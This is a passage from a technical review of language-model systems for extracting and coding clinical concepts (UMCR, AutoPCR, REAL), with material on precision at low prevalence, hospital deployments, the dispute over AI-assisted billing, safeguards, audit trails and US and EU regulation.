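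On research abstracts, scored by document, GPT-3.5 reached an F1 of 0.16 when it produced the HPO codes itself and 0.56 when it chose from search results. On notes from genetics examinations, the search raised F1 from 0.29 to 0.66. Shlyk and colleagues also tested a version that always took the top search result. Compared with that version, letting GPT-3.5 choose raised precision on the abstracts from 0.40 to 0.68 and left recall almost unchanged, so it helped there mainly by rejecting bad matches. On the notes, it also raised recall, from 0.49 to 0.67.

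In REAL, the right concept was among the three candidates only about 65% of the time for the abstracts and 78% for the notes, and longer lists didn't help much. Sometimes the problem was the definition GPT-3.5 wrote. For "scars on axillary lines bilaterally", it described marks on the skin of the armpits, and the search returned armpit freckling and armpit lymph nodes instead of scarring. Poor candidates may also have limited the retrieval setting that Born and colleagues tested, which nearly eliminated invented codes but had an F1 of only 0.19 to 0.23.

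### A better search or a better model

*AutoPCR* (Tao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) searches for matching concepts with SapBERT, a small model already trained on UMLS synonyms so that different names for one concept get similar embeddings. If the closest concept has a similarity above 0.95, AutoPCR accepts it without using a language model. Between 0.85 and 0.95, a language model chooses from up to five candidates or rejects them all. Below 0.85, AutoPCR drops the mention.

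Tao and colleagues then removed or replaced one part at a time. The scores are average F1 on three HPO datasets.

| Version | F1 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.793 |
| SapBERT replaced by the general embedding model that REAL used | 0.762 |
| SapBERT replaced by a similar model without the synonym training | 0.620 |
| No language model, only matches above 0.95 | 0.774 |

A poor choice of embedding model lowered the average score by 0.17, while removing the language model lowered it by only 0.02. The language model raised the score by 0.05 on the genetics notes, which are terse and messy, but slightly lowered it on a set of notes about families with intellectual disabilities.

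Switching between leading language models changed F1 by less than 0.01. Also sending near-certain matches to the language model made the results worse, because it rejected some correct answers. *Development and Evaluation of SNOMED CT Automated Mapping Tool* similarly reports that, in an early trial, adding a general language model often gave the same results as the embedding search alone.

AutoPCR also adapts quickly to a new terminology. Preparing it for a list of 13,315 diseases took 2.6 minutes, compared with about 15 hours for PhenoTagger, which needs retraining. This speed matters for a terminology like SNOMED CT, which changes every month.

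### Searching over several turns

In the designs above, the model gets one list of candidates. If the list is bad, it can only reject it. Lamarche and Zouag (2026), in *UMCR*, let the model search again. Their system has five stages:

1. Software computes an embedding for each concept from its name and synonyms, and sets up tools for searching the terminology. This happens once per terminology.
2. A person condenses the annotation guidelines for the dataset into a short structured file that says what to include, what to leave out and how to choose codes.
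3. The model lists the mentions in the text. Software adds any words that exactly match a name in the terminology.
4. The model looks for the right concept for each mention, one action at a time, with a limit of eight actions. Exact matches skip this stage and get their concept directly.
5. The model checks each pair of mention and concept against the guidelines and removes those that break a rule.

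In the fourth stage, the model can search for any words, open a concept to read its definition and synonyms, or list the broader, narrower and neighbouring concepts. It can also adjust the boundaries of the mention. It finishes by choosing a concept or deciding that none fits. Each search combines exact matching, BM25 and embeddings, and returns ten candidates.

For "SOB" in the invented note, the search might go like this:

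| Turn | Action | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for "SOB" | The ten candidates are a mixed bag |
| 2 | Search for "shortness of breath" | Dyspnoea is near the top |
| 3 | Open dyspnoea | "Shortness of breath" is one of its synonyms |
| 4 | List narrower concepts | They include dyspnoea on exertion and dyspnoea at rest |
| 5 | List broader concepts | They are too general |
| 6 | Commit to dyspnoea | |

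The note doesn't mention exertion or rest, so the model should keep the general concept. A fixed list doesn't allow the second turn. The model can interpret "SOB" in a note about a patient who "denies CP" and use that meaning to write a better query.

This example is only an illustration, because "SOB" would skip the search if the terminology listed it as a name. On the four datasets that Lamarche and Zouag examined closely, 64% to 87% of mentions skipped the search. Their average of 5.3 tool calls per mention covers only the mentions that needed it. On hospital discharge notes, about one mention in five needed the search, so the average over all mentions was about one call.

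The shortcut saves time, but if a terminology lists "CP" as a name for cerebral palsy, the system could link the man's chest pain to that concept without using the sentence as context. The final check might also miss the error, because its prompt contains the guidelines and the pairs but not the note.

*ClinQueryAgent* (2026) describes a system that searches for concepts in a British National Health Service database to assemble groups of patients. The system can also use the vocabularies of OHDSI, an international network for research on health records, to identify Ozempic as a brand of semaglutide. In *Extraction of Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) Concepts from Clinical Notes*, Larsen, Campbell and colleagues gave several models access to HPO tools. Lamarche and Zouag report that this improved results across the models.

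### UMCR on 11 datasets

Lamarche and Zouag ran UMCR, AutoPCR and REAL with the same open model, Qwen3.8-27B, and compared them with three rule-based systems, QuickUMLS, the NCBO Annotator and FastHPOCR. The table gives F1 scores, counting an output as correct if it overlaps the right mention and has the right code. The last column shows the best system trained on labelled examples or on the terminology, where they tested one.

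| Dataset | UMCR | AutoPCR | REAL | Best rule-based | Best trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShARe/CLEF, discharge notes | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| MIMIC-IV, discharge notes | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| BioC-GS, genetics notes | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| GSC+, abstracts (HPO) | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| NCBI Disease, abstracts | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
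| BC5CDR, abstracts | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| MedMentions, abstracts | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.18 | not tested |
| TAC-ADR, drug labels | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Mantra, patents and drug labels | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.25 | not tested |
| CADEC, patient forum posts | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| COMETA, social media | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.11 | not tested |

UMCR averaged 0.51, AutoPCR 0.40 and REAL 0.29. The three rule-based systems averaged 0.27 to 0.31, so REAL was no better than rules overall, even though it searches the terminology. On the ShARe/CLEF discharge notes, REAL scored 0.26, much worse than the rule-based systems, which scored 0.45 or 0.46.

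Because the three prompted systems used the same model, the gap between REAL and UMCR must come mostly from their design. UMCR even did better with an older 8-billion-parameter model than REAL did with the 27-billion-parameter one.

Part of that gap comes from finding mentions rather than choosing codes. On the ShARe/CLEF notes, UMCR's F1 for finding mentions was 0.73, compared with 0.39 for REAL and 0.59 to 0.63 for the rules. The share of found mentions that got the right code, calculated by dividing the F1 with codes by the F1 without them, was 77% for UMCR, 67% for REAL and 71% to 77% for the rules. UMCR's lead over the rules on these notes therefore came almost entirely from finding more of the right mentions.

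A separate experiment gives better evidence about normalisation. Lamarche and Zouag replaced the multi-turn search with a single list of candidates and left the earlier stages unchanged. F1 fell by 0.04 to 0.12 across the four datasets they tried, a large effect given that at most 36% of mentions entered the search. Instructing the model to look at related concepts before choosing a code also raised F1 by 0.01 to 0.05 compared with leaving that step optional.

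Some systems trained on the same kind of text still beat UMCR on MIMIC-IV, NCBI Disease and CADEC, but not on BC5CDR. On MIMIC-IV, KIRI, the dictionary that won the SNOMED CT competition, scored 0.55 against UMCR's 0.35. KIRI found only slightly more mentions, but it gave the right code to about 81% of those it found, compared with 57% for UMCR. This fits the idea that KIRI had learned the annotators' habits. The comparison may somewhat overstate KIRI's lead, since UMCR's score covers the whole collection, and some of those notes may have gone into KIRI's dictionary.

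A model trained on one kind of text can also do poorly on another. CONORM, which was trained on the CADEC forum posts, scored 0.65 on them but only 0.15 on drug labels, where UMCR scored 0.66. *SNO-PI* (2026) describes a way to rely less on labelled notes. Its models first learn from the names and relationships in SNOMED CT, so they can recognise concepts that never appear in the labelled examples.

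UMCR's lead over AutoPCR is less certain than its lead over REAL. In their own paper, Tao and colleagues report an F1 of 0.73 for AutoPCR on the NCBI Disease abstracts, but it scored only 0.40 when Lamarche and Zouag ran it, compared with 0.50 for UMCR. The two teams used different language models and prepared the disease terminologies differently. Lamarche and Zouag built theirs from the UMLS and merged the results of separate runs, which may have caused every system to miss some correct answers.

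UMCR is also slow. Each call to the model took about five seconds on a high-end graphics processor, or about 2 seconds per sentence for the ShARe/CLEF notes and 18 for the genetics notes. At 2 seconds per sentence, a 100-sentence discharge summary would take more than three minutes if the calls ran one after another.

### Keeping the model away from the codes

In most of these designs, the model still writes out the code it has chosen, so it can make a copying error. A stricter design lets the model write only words, and ordinary software supplies the code.

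In *A Configuration-Only, Sharable Pipeline for Stable Zero-Shot CDM Grounding of NLP Targets*, Kennedy, Houghtaling and colleagues proposed such a system to the OHDSI network. For each condition, the model fills in a form with the condition's name, its status, whether the note negates it, and whether it belongs to the patient or a relative. Software then looks up the name in a local copy of the OHDSI vocabularies and converts the match to a standard concept. If it finds no match, it returns no code. The system needs no connection to an outside service and works with Llama 3 8B, which can run on a good laptop.

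*Synthetic Hospital* takes the same precaution by discarding any SNOMED CT code the model proposes. Its software looks for an exact name first, then tries the map from ICD-10-CM, then a near-exact spelling, and finally the closest SapBERT embedding. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) describes a system in which the model can suggest new search terms, but the software leaves out any term it can't match.

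Kennedy and colleagues first tested their system on synthetic notes. It gave exactly the right code for 72% of conditions, compared with 20% for medspaCy with QuickUMLS. Counting slightly broader or narrower codes as correct raised the figures to 96% and 64%. The exact scores probably favour the new system, because GPT-4.1 wrote both the notes and the condition names, and the reference codes came from looking up those names in the same vocabularies.

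The second test is more convincing because it used 676 real labels from radiotherapy records. These are short descriptions of the treated area, such as "rt hip + femur", that staff type into a 20-character field. Human reviewers judged the results.

| System | Correct | Too general or a near match | Wrong | No code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B with lookup | 85% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| medspaCy with QuickUMLS | 56% | 4% | 1% | 39% |
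| Usagi | 62% | 18% | 21% | 0% |

The lookup prevented invented codes, but some of the codes chosen were still wrong. medspaCy made fewer outright errors, mostly because it left so many labels without a code. Usagi assigned a code to every label and was wrong about a fifth of the time. The reviewers were fairly lenient. For "t9-l3", which runs from the chest part of the spine into the lower back, Llama 3 returned only the chest part, and the reviewers marked it correct.

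## Using extraction in hospitals and research

If a disease is rare, a system that finds 95% of the notes recording it and wrongly flags only 2% of the rest will still produce mostly false alarms. Whether the results are still useful depends on what they are for and whether anyone checks them.

### Precision when a condition is rare

Suppose a hospital searches 100,000 notes for a condition that 1% of them record, using a system with a recall of 95% and a specificity of 98%. The system finds 950 of the 1,000 notes with the condition. It also flags 2% of the other 99,000 notes, which adds 1,980 false positives. Only 950 of the 2,930 flagged notes record the condition, so the precision is about 32%.

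Precision changes with the prevalence of the condition, even if the system stays the same:

precision = recall × prevalence / (recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

| Notes with the condition | True positives | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,998 | 5% |
| 1% | 950 | 1,980 | 32% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 1,800 | 84% |
| 30% | 28,500 | 1,400 | 95% |

To reach 90% precision at 1% prevalence with the same recall, the system would need a specificity of about 99.9%.

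Precision depends on how common a condition is, so published figures are hard to carry over to other patients. *Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) lists a study in which Pan and colleagues ran a small open model on the notes of 3,088 patients in a Canadian cardiac registry. For heart attacks, recall was 88%, specificity 63% and precision 77%. Those figures imply that about 58% of the patients had had a heart attack, which is plausible in a cardiac registry. In a group where only 5% had had one, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of about 11%.

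### Which errors matter for which use

Public health teams can live with false positives if the rate is steady, but the false positives still distort the trend. If an outbreak doubles the prevalence in the example from 1% to 2%, the number of flagged notes rises from 2,930 to 3,860, an increase of only 32%. A team that knows the error rates can correct for this:

true prevalence = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

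With 3.86% of notes flagged, this gives (0.0386 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02), or 2%. The correction fails if the false alarm rate changes. A rise from 2% to 3% would produce 3,920 flagged notes without an outbreak, more than the real doubling produced. Missed cases matter most at the start of an outbreak or for a disease so rare that a single case requires action.

False cases are the bigger problem for a research cohort. At 32% precision, about two-thirds of the cohort wouldn't have the disease. If a drug cut the risk of some outcome by 30% in people with the disease and had no effect on anyone else, a study of this cohort would find a reduction of only about 10%, assuming people with and without the disease started with the same risk.

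Extraction can also be less accurate for some groups of patients than for others. *Clinical Information Extraction From Notes of Veterans With Lymphoid Malignancies* (He, Moldenhauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule-based system built for American veterans with cancers such as lymphoma and myeloma. The system found 93% of the mentions of the main diagnosis in notes about White patients and 85% in notes about Black patients, with precision of 70% and 60% respectively. For substance use, recall was higher for Black patients (76%) than for White patients (61%). The statistical tests probably overstate how certain these differences are, because they treated mentions as independent although many came from the same notes. Still, a cohort selected with this system could under-represent Black veterans without anyone noticing.

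In billing, the costly error is a diagnosis that the doctor never stated, even if the patient has it.

In decision support, errors about allergies and drugs are among the most dangerous. If the software misses "allergic to penicillin", a doctor may prescribe penicillin and get no warning. If it records "no penicillin allergy" as an allergy, the patient may get worse antibiotics for years, because allergies tend to stay in a record. Confusing two drugs with similar names, such as hydralazine (for blood pressure) and hydroxyzine (an antihistamine), would produce a valid code for the wrong drug and trigger the wrong warnings. An average F1 across all concepts barely reflects errors like these, so a hospital would have to test allergies and drugs separately.

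### Tests in Calgary and Wuhan

Martin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction*, tested how well open models could reproduce a human chart review from real hospital notes. The reviewers had read the charts of 10,659 adults admitted to a Calgary hospital between 2017 and 2022 and recorded their other illnesses. The last two columns below convert the average scores into numbers of patients, for a condition that 100 patients have.

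| Model | Recall | Precision | Missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 0.40 | 3 | about 145 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.96 | 0.70 | 4 | about 41 |
| Phi 4 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 19 | about 24 |

The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, missed almost no patients with the condition, but most of the patients it flagged didn't have it. It might serve as a first filter before human review, but would be a poor way to build a cohort on its own. Llama 3 70B and Phi 4 have nearly the same F1 (0.81 and 0.79) but make different errors. A team able to check the results would prefer Llama 3 70B, while one that can't might prefer Phi 4.

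These are averages, and the results varied considerably between conditions. Martin and colleagues conclude that language models are already good enough to consider in place of some administrative data. That seems reasonable for conditions that hospitals code badly, but a researcher would need to compare the model with the billing codes for each condition. All three models are fairly old, and newer ones of the same size may do better.

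*The Performance of Large Language Models in Extracting Intestinal Symptoms*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, describes a test in Wuhan of 12 open models for use in surveillance. The models had to find six symptoms, such as diarrhoea and vomiting, in 1,000 outpatient complaints. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, did best, with a macro-averaged F1 of 0.89. A version about a fifth of that size reached 0.85. No style of prompt was consistently best.

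The Wuhan task was much easier than reading a discharge summary. A typical complaint was a single line reporting, for example, a fever for two days with diarrhoea three times a day. Zhang and colleagues also selected complaints by keyword before drawing the sample, so the test can't measure how often patients describe a symptom in words that aren't on the keyword list.

In the Wuhan set-up, if a model's reply contained no readable list, the software recorded that the patient had no symptoms. This would be risky in a live system because a batch of badly formatted replies would look like a fall in disease. Recording those replies as failures would avoid the problem.

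### AI coding in Liège

Heirman, Kolh and Ittoo, in *AI vs Human Coding in DRG Severity*, compared human coders with a commercial product, Solventum 360, on 18,515 stays at the university hospital in Liège in 2025. Belgium finances hospitals partly through diagnosis-related groups, which sort stays by diagnosis and severity. The two sets of codes put 10,312 stays, or 56%, in the same group.

The result can't count as evidence about language models, because the poster doesn't specify what kind of AI the product uses and its maker was selling coding software under the 360 name years before GPT-4 existed.

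The researchers then picked 2,563 stays that were rated more severe under the AI codes, and 25 professional coders checked whether the extra diagnoses were real. Many were, but the poster gives no count. The researchers conclude that AI alone is unreliable, that human coding alone is incomplete, and that hospitals should combine them. Without the count, the evidence for the first two claims is thin. The review also covered only stays where the AI raised the severity, so it couldn't measure how often the product missed a diagnosis that a human had coded.

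Heirman and colleagues report a 15% increase in the capacity that the hospital could justify for funding, equal to 7.67 beds. The 15% probably refers to a smaller group of stays than the full 18,515. If the average stay they report, 5.79 days, applies to all 18,515 stays, those patients filled about 294 beds, and 7.67 beds is under 3% of that.

### The dispute over American hospital bills

In the United States, insurers and hospitals disagree about whether the extra diagnoses are real. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), a federation of health insurers, estimated in September 2026 that hospitals' AI tools had cost its member plans $942 million over two years. LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that BCBSA found no matching increase in treatment, which it would expect if patients were sicker.

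An extra diagnosis can move a hospital stay into a group that pays the hospital more. BCBSA's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* summarises an earlier analysis, which found that a rise in one diagnosis, anaemia after sudden blood loss, added $22 million to the cost of maternity admissions in a year. Women commonly lose blood during childbirth, and their haemoglobin often falls. Software that notices the low value and prompts the doctor to write "anaemia" may be correcting an omission, or it may be adding a diagnosis that made no difference to the patient's care. The CDC coding guidelines allow a hospital to report additional diagnoses only if they affected care, for example by requiring tests, treatment or closer monitoring.

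The size of the effect is uncertain. In March 2026, BCBSA put the nationwide cost at about $2.3 billion, with $663 million for inpatients and at least $1.67 billion for outpatients. The total covers three years and more than one group of insurers, so it isn't comparable with the $942 million. The link to AI in the March analysis was also indirect. Blue Health Intelligence's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* argues that the change in coding is consistent with vendors' announcements and hospitals' answers to surveys about AI. DHInsights' *Is AI-driven coding fueling a rise in healthcare costs?* (2026) notes that the research leaves many questions open, including which hospitals were using the tools.

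Razia Hashmi, BCBSA's vice president of clinical affairs, defended the September estimate by asking why two similar hospitals with similar patients would code differently. Hashmi accepted that some of the extra coding might be correct but thought upcoding, or billing for more severe illness than the patient had, was more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*).

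A month before the estimate, the American Hospital Association (AHA) called claims of this kind unsubstantiated in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). It attributed the change to older and sicker patients, new coding rules, and the move of simpler cases to outpatient clinics, and stressed that people still validate the codes. A standard measure of how ill hospital patients are rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024. LaPointe reports that the software companies argue their tools make up for years of incomplete documentation. A provider-side expert in HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) made the same argument about the March figures.

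Ageing is a weak explanation for more anaemia among women giving birth, and a national rise in illness wouldn't explain a difference between two similar hospitals. Insurers can't tell from claims whether the added diagnoses are justified, because claims include the codes but not the notes. Someone would have to read the notes for a random sample of stays, as the Liège coders did for the stays they selected, and publish how many of the added diagnoses the notes supported.

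Both sides also have money at stake. AHA accuses insurers of cutting payments automatically without reading the records, and of exaggerating illness themselves in Medicare Advantage, where the government pays private plans more for sicker members. Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, covers a report from outside the dispute, by the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products. The report also found that the tools raise costs, and one health system gained $1,004 in revenue per provider per month. Extra revenue doesn't show that the added codes were wrong, however. The tools include scribes that write notes from recorded conversations, so none of these sums measures the effect of concept extraction alone.

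### Repeating a result

A dictionary lookup gives the same answer every time unless someone changes the software or the dictionary, but a language model's answer may change from run to run. In Rough and colleagues' test, GPT-4's F1 varied by six points over five runs, even with the randomness setting at zero.

One way to measure consistency is to process the same notes twice and compare the results. Chen and colleagues suggest the Jaccard score, the number of items that both runs returned divided by the number that either returned. If one run on the invented note returns "SOB", "CP" and "MI", and another returns "SOB", "CP" and "BMI 37", they share two of four items and score 0.5. High agreement doesn't mean the answers are right, since a model can repeat its mistakes.

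Model changes are a bigger problem for long projects. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025. In September 2025 it announced that it would end programmers' access to the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 in March 2026. Soroush and colleagues used that version in their test of billing codes, so other researchers can no longer count on repeating the test with the same model. OpenAI sets a separate retirement date for each version, and a study that reports only "GPT-4" doesn't identify which one it used.

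Switching to a newer model can make data from before and after the change hard to compare, even though the newer model will usually score higher. If a hospital switches models in June and the number of patients with heart failure jumps, it can't tell how much of the jump is real unless it also runs the new model on older notes. Chen and colleagues recommend keeping the model version, prompt, output format and any reference material fixed. Before a change, the hospital would run the new version on a stored set of notes, try it on a small share of live work, and keep the old version available in case it has to switch back.

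Open models make this easier because a hospital can keep the model file indefinitely. Keeping the file doesn't guarantee identical output, though. The Wuhan team, for example, ran its models at a temperature of 0.2, which leaves some randomness in the replies.

### Cost and speed

Running the model may be the cheapest part of a project. Suppose each of the 100,000 notes takes 1,500 tokens and a model costs $1 per million input tokens. Reading all the notes once would cost $150, plus the cost of output. If a reviewer then spends two minutes on each of the 2,930 flagged notes, the review takes about 98 hours and, at $40 an hour, costs about $3,900.

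The prices are invented, but the proportions show why a more expensive model can save money. In Calgary, Llama 3.2 3B flagged about 243 patients for every 100 who had a condition, and Llama 3 70B flagged about 137. For every 100 patients with the condition, the larger model would save more than a hundred chart reviews and miss almost no additional patients.

Designs that call the model many times are slower. UMCR, which searches the terminology over several turns, took about 2 seconds per sentence on one set of hospital notes. At that rate, 100,000 notes averaging 20 sentences each would take about 46 days on one graphics processor. Adding processors would shorten the wait but raise the cost.

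Language models can be too slow for very large collections. The health platform in Wuhan holds about 168 million outpatient records from three years. At one second per record, one model on one machine would need more than five years to process them. A simple filter that selects records for the model can make such a job practical. In another study that Chen and colleagues list, Johnson and colleagues combined search terms with yes-or-no questions to the open model Gemma 2 on 116,373 American veterans' pathology reports. F1 was between 0.95 and 0.99 for colorectal cancer and the precancerous changes that can lead to it. The risk is that the search terms miss relevant reports, which are then never passed to the model.

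Chen and colleagues advise hospitals to record typical and slowest response times, cost per document, minutes of human review and the share of results that reviewers correct. A slow response hardly matters for a research database that a hospital updates overnight, but it does for a drug warning that must appear before the doctor signs the prescription.

### Privacy and local models

Clinical notes contain some of the most sensitive information people share, and using a hosted model requires the hospital to send them to another company. For this reason, He and colleagues didn't test OpenAI's models on the veterans' notes. Other institutions have found acceptable arrangements, since the lung cancer and Crohn's disease studies both ran GPT-4 on real patients' notes.

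Running an open model inside the hospital avoids the transfer. The Wuhan platform has no internet connection, and Zhang and colleagues ran all 12 models on one workstation with a 48-gigabyte graphics card. They used compressed versions, which need less memory but may be slightly less accurate.

Local models used to be a poor substitute. He and colleagues tried two older ones, Llama 2 and FLAN-T5, and then went back to rules. Llama 2 had trouble following the instructions. FLAN-T5 found only 16 of 137 mentions of how well patients could function day to day and 263 of 1,347 mentions of a diagnosis, and it also returned passages that weren't in the notes. The results from Calgary and Wuhan suggest that newer open models have largely closed this gap for simple questions, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

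Running the model on site doesn't remove every privacy risk. Prompts, replies and log files contain patient information, and staff who have no right to see a patient's chart could read it there. Hospitals need to limit access to these files and delete them when the project no longer needs them. Removing names before processing helps, though the software can miss some. The Wuhan team used text patterns to remove them.

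### Safeguards

No single check catches every kind of error, because a wrong answer can have a valid code and a genuine quotation behind it.

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the format of the reply | Unreadable output, empty fields | Wrong answers in the right format |
| Checking the code against the current terminology | Invented and retired codes | Real codes for the wrong concept |
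| Requiring a quotation and searching the note for it | Findings based on made-up text | Genuine text that the model misread |
| Scoring a sample of local notes | Repeated errors, such as unfamiliar abbreviations | Rare errors, and changes after the test |
| Human review of the results | Wrong meanings, unsupported diagnoses | Cases the system never flagged |

Suppose a model reads "Father had MI" and records a heart attack for the patient. The reply passes all three automatic checks because its format is right, its code (22298006) is real and active, and its quotation, "had MI", appears word for word in the note. Only a reader who sees the word "Father" before the quotation will notice the mistake, so software should show reviewers the whole sentence and, ideally, the heading above it.

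Quotations are still worth requiring. They would have exposed the passages that FLAN-T5 made up, and they make review much faster because the reader doesn't have to search a long chart. For billing, a quotation also shows whether the doctor stated the diagnosis or the model inferred it from a test result. A hospital could send inferred diagnoses to the doctor as questions and keep them out of the bill until the doctor answers.

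Testing on local notes catches problems that can't be predicted from a published score. He and colleagues found that many of their system's false positives came from blank forms. The system treated an empty tick box beside "Multiple Myeloma" as a diagnosis, for example. Excluding templates fixed most of these errors, but a hospital with different forms would have to find the errors its own forms cause.

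Precision is easy to check this way. Reading 200 of the 2,930 flagged notes would give a precision of about 32%, with a margin of error of 6 or 7 percentage points. Recall is much harder to check for a rare condition. The 97,070 notes that the system didn't flag contain only 50 missed cases, or about one in 1,900, so a reviewer could read a thousand of them and find none. Adding notes that contain likely keywords finds more cases per hour, and He and colleagues did this for their rarer topics. The recall estimated from such a sample is probably too high, because a system is most likely to miss notes without the keywords.

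Human review becomes less reliable as the system improves. Someone who has approved 50 correct answers in a row may stop reading carefully. Chen and colleagues list this tendency to trust the system as a main risk of review, along with fatigue. Hospitals can reduce reviewers' workload by sending them only the doubtful cases, such as those that fail an automatic check or on which a language model and a rule-based tool disagree. They should also include some cases that look certain, because otherwise nobody will find the errors among them.

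### Audit trails

When an insurer questions a bill or a researcher questions a cohort, the hospital must be able to show where each code came from. Chen and colleagues describe a system that logs every run, including the input, the settings, the model and prompt versions, the results of the automatic checks and any human corrections. It stores each correction beside the relevant passage. For a coded concept, the log should also record the terminology release.

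Errors are easier to trace in rule-based tools, because a programmer can find and fix the dictionary entry or pattern that produced a wrong code. A language model can give a reason for its answer, but that reason is also generated text and may not describe how the model reached the answer. It may also contain errors, as clinicians found with GPT-4 in Liu and colleagues' study. An auditor can usually get what they need from the log, which can include the passage the model quoted and who approved the result, but not why the model chose that code.

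### American and European rules

Regulators focus mainly on a program's purpose, so the same extraction software can face strict rules in one department and almost none in another.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software for administrative work, including billing, from this category. It also excludes decision support software for health professionals if it does not analyse medical images or signals, works with medical information such as notes, supports the professional's decision, and lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

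The last condition is the hardest for a language model to meet. A doctor has nothing to review if a warning reads only "possible drug interaction," but has much more to review if it includes the sentence listing each drug and an explanation of the known interaction. The FDA relaxed one point in its guidance on decision support in January 2026. It doesn't intend to enforce the device rules just because software offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software that patients use themselves doesn't qualify for this exclusion.

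The EU AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs an assessment by an outside body under the EU's device rules. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs such an assessment, so an extraction tool that supplies data for drug warnings would probably be high-risk. Its maker would have to manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs and design the product for human oversight. Hospitals that use it would have to keep the logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee the tool.

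A tool that only prepares bills generally isn't a medical device, and the act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Data protection law still applies to the notes in both cases. The research exemption wouldn't cover a research tool that a hospital connected to its prescribing system.

The act originally set August 2027 as the start date for the high-risk duties for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028, so a hospital buying such software should check which date applies.
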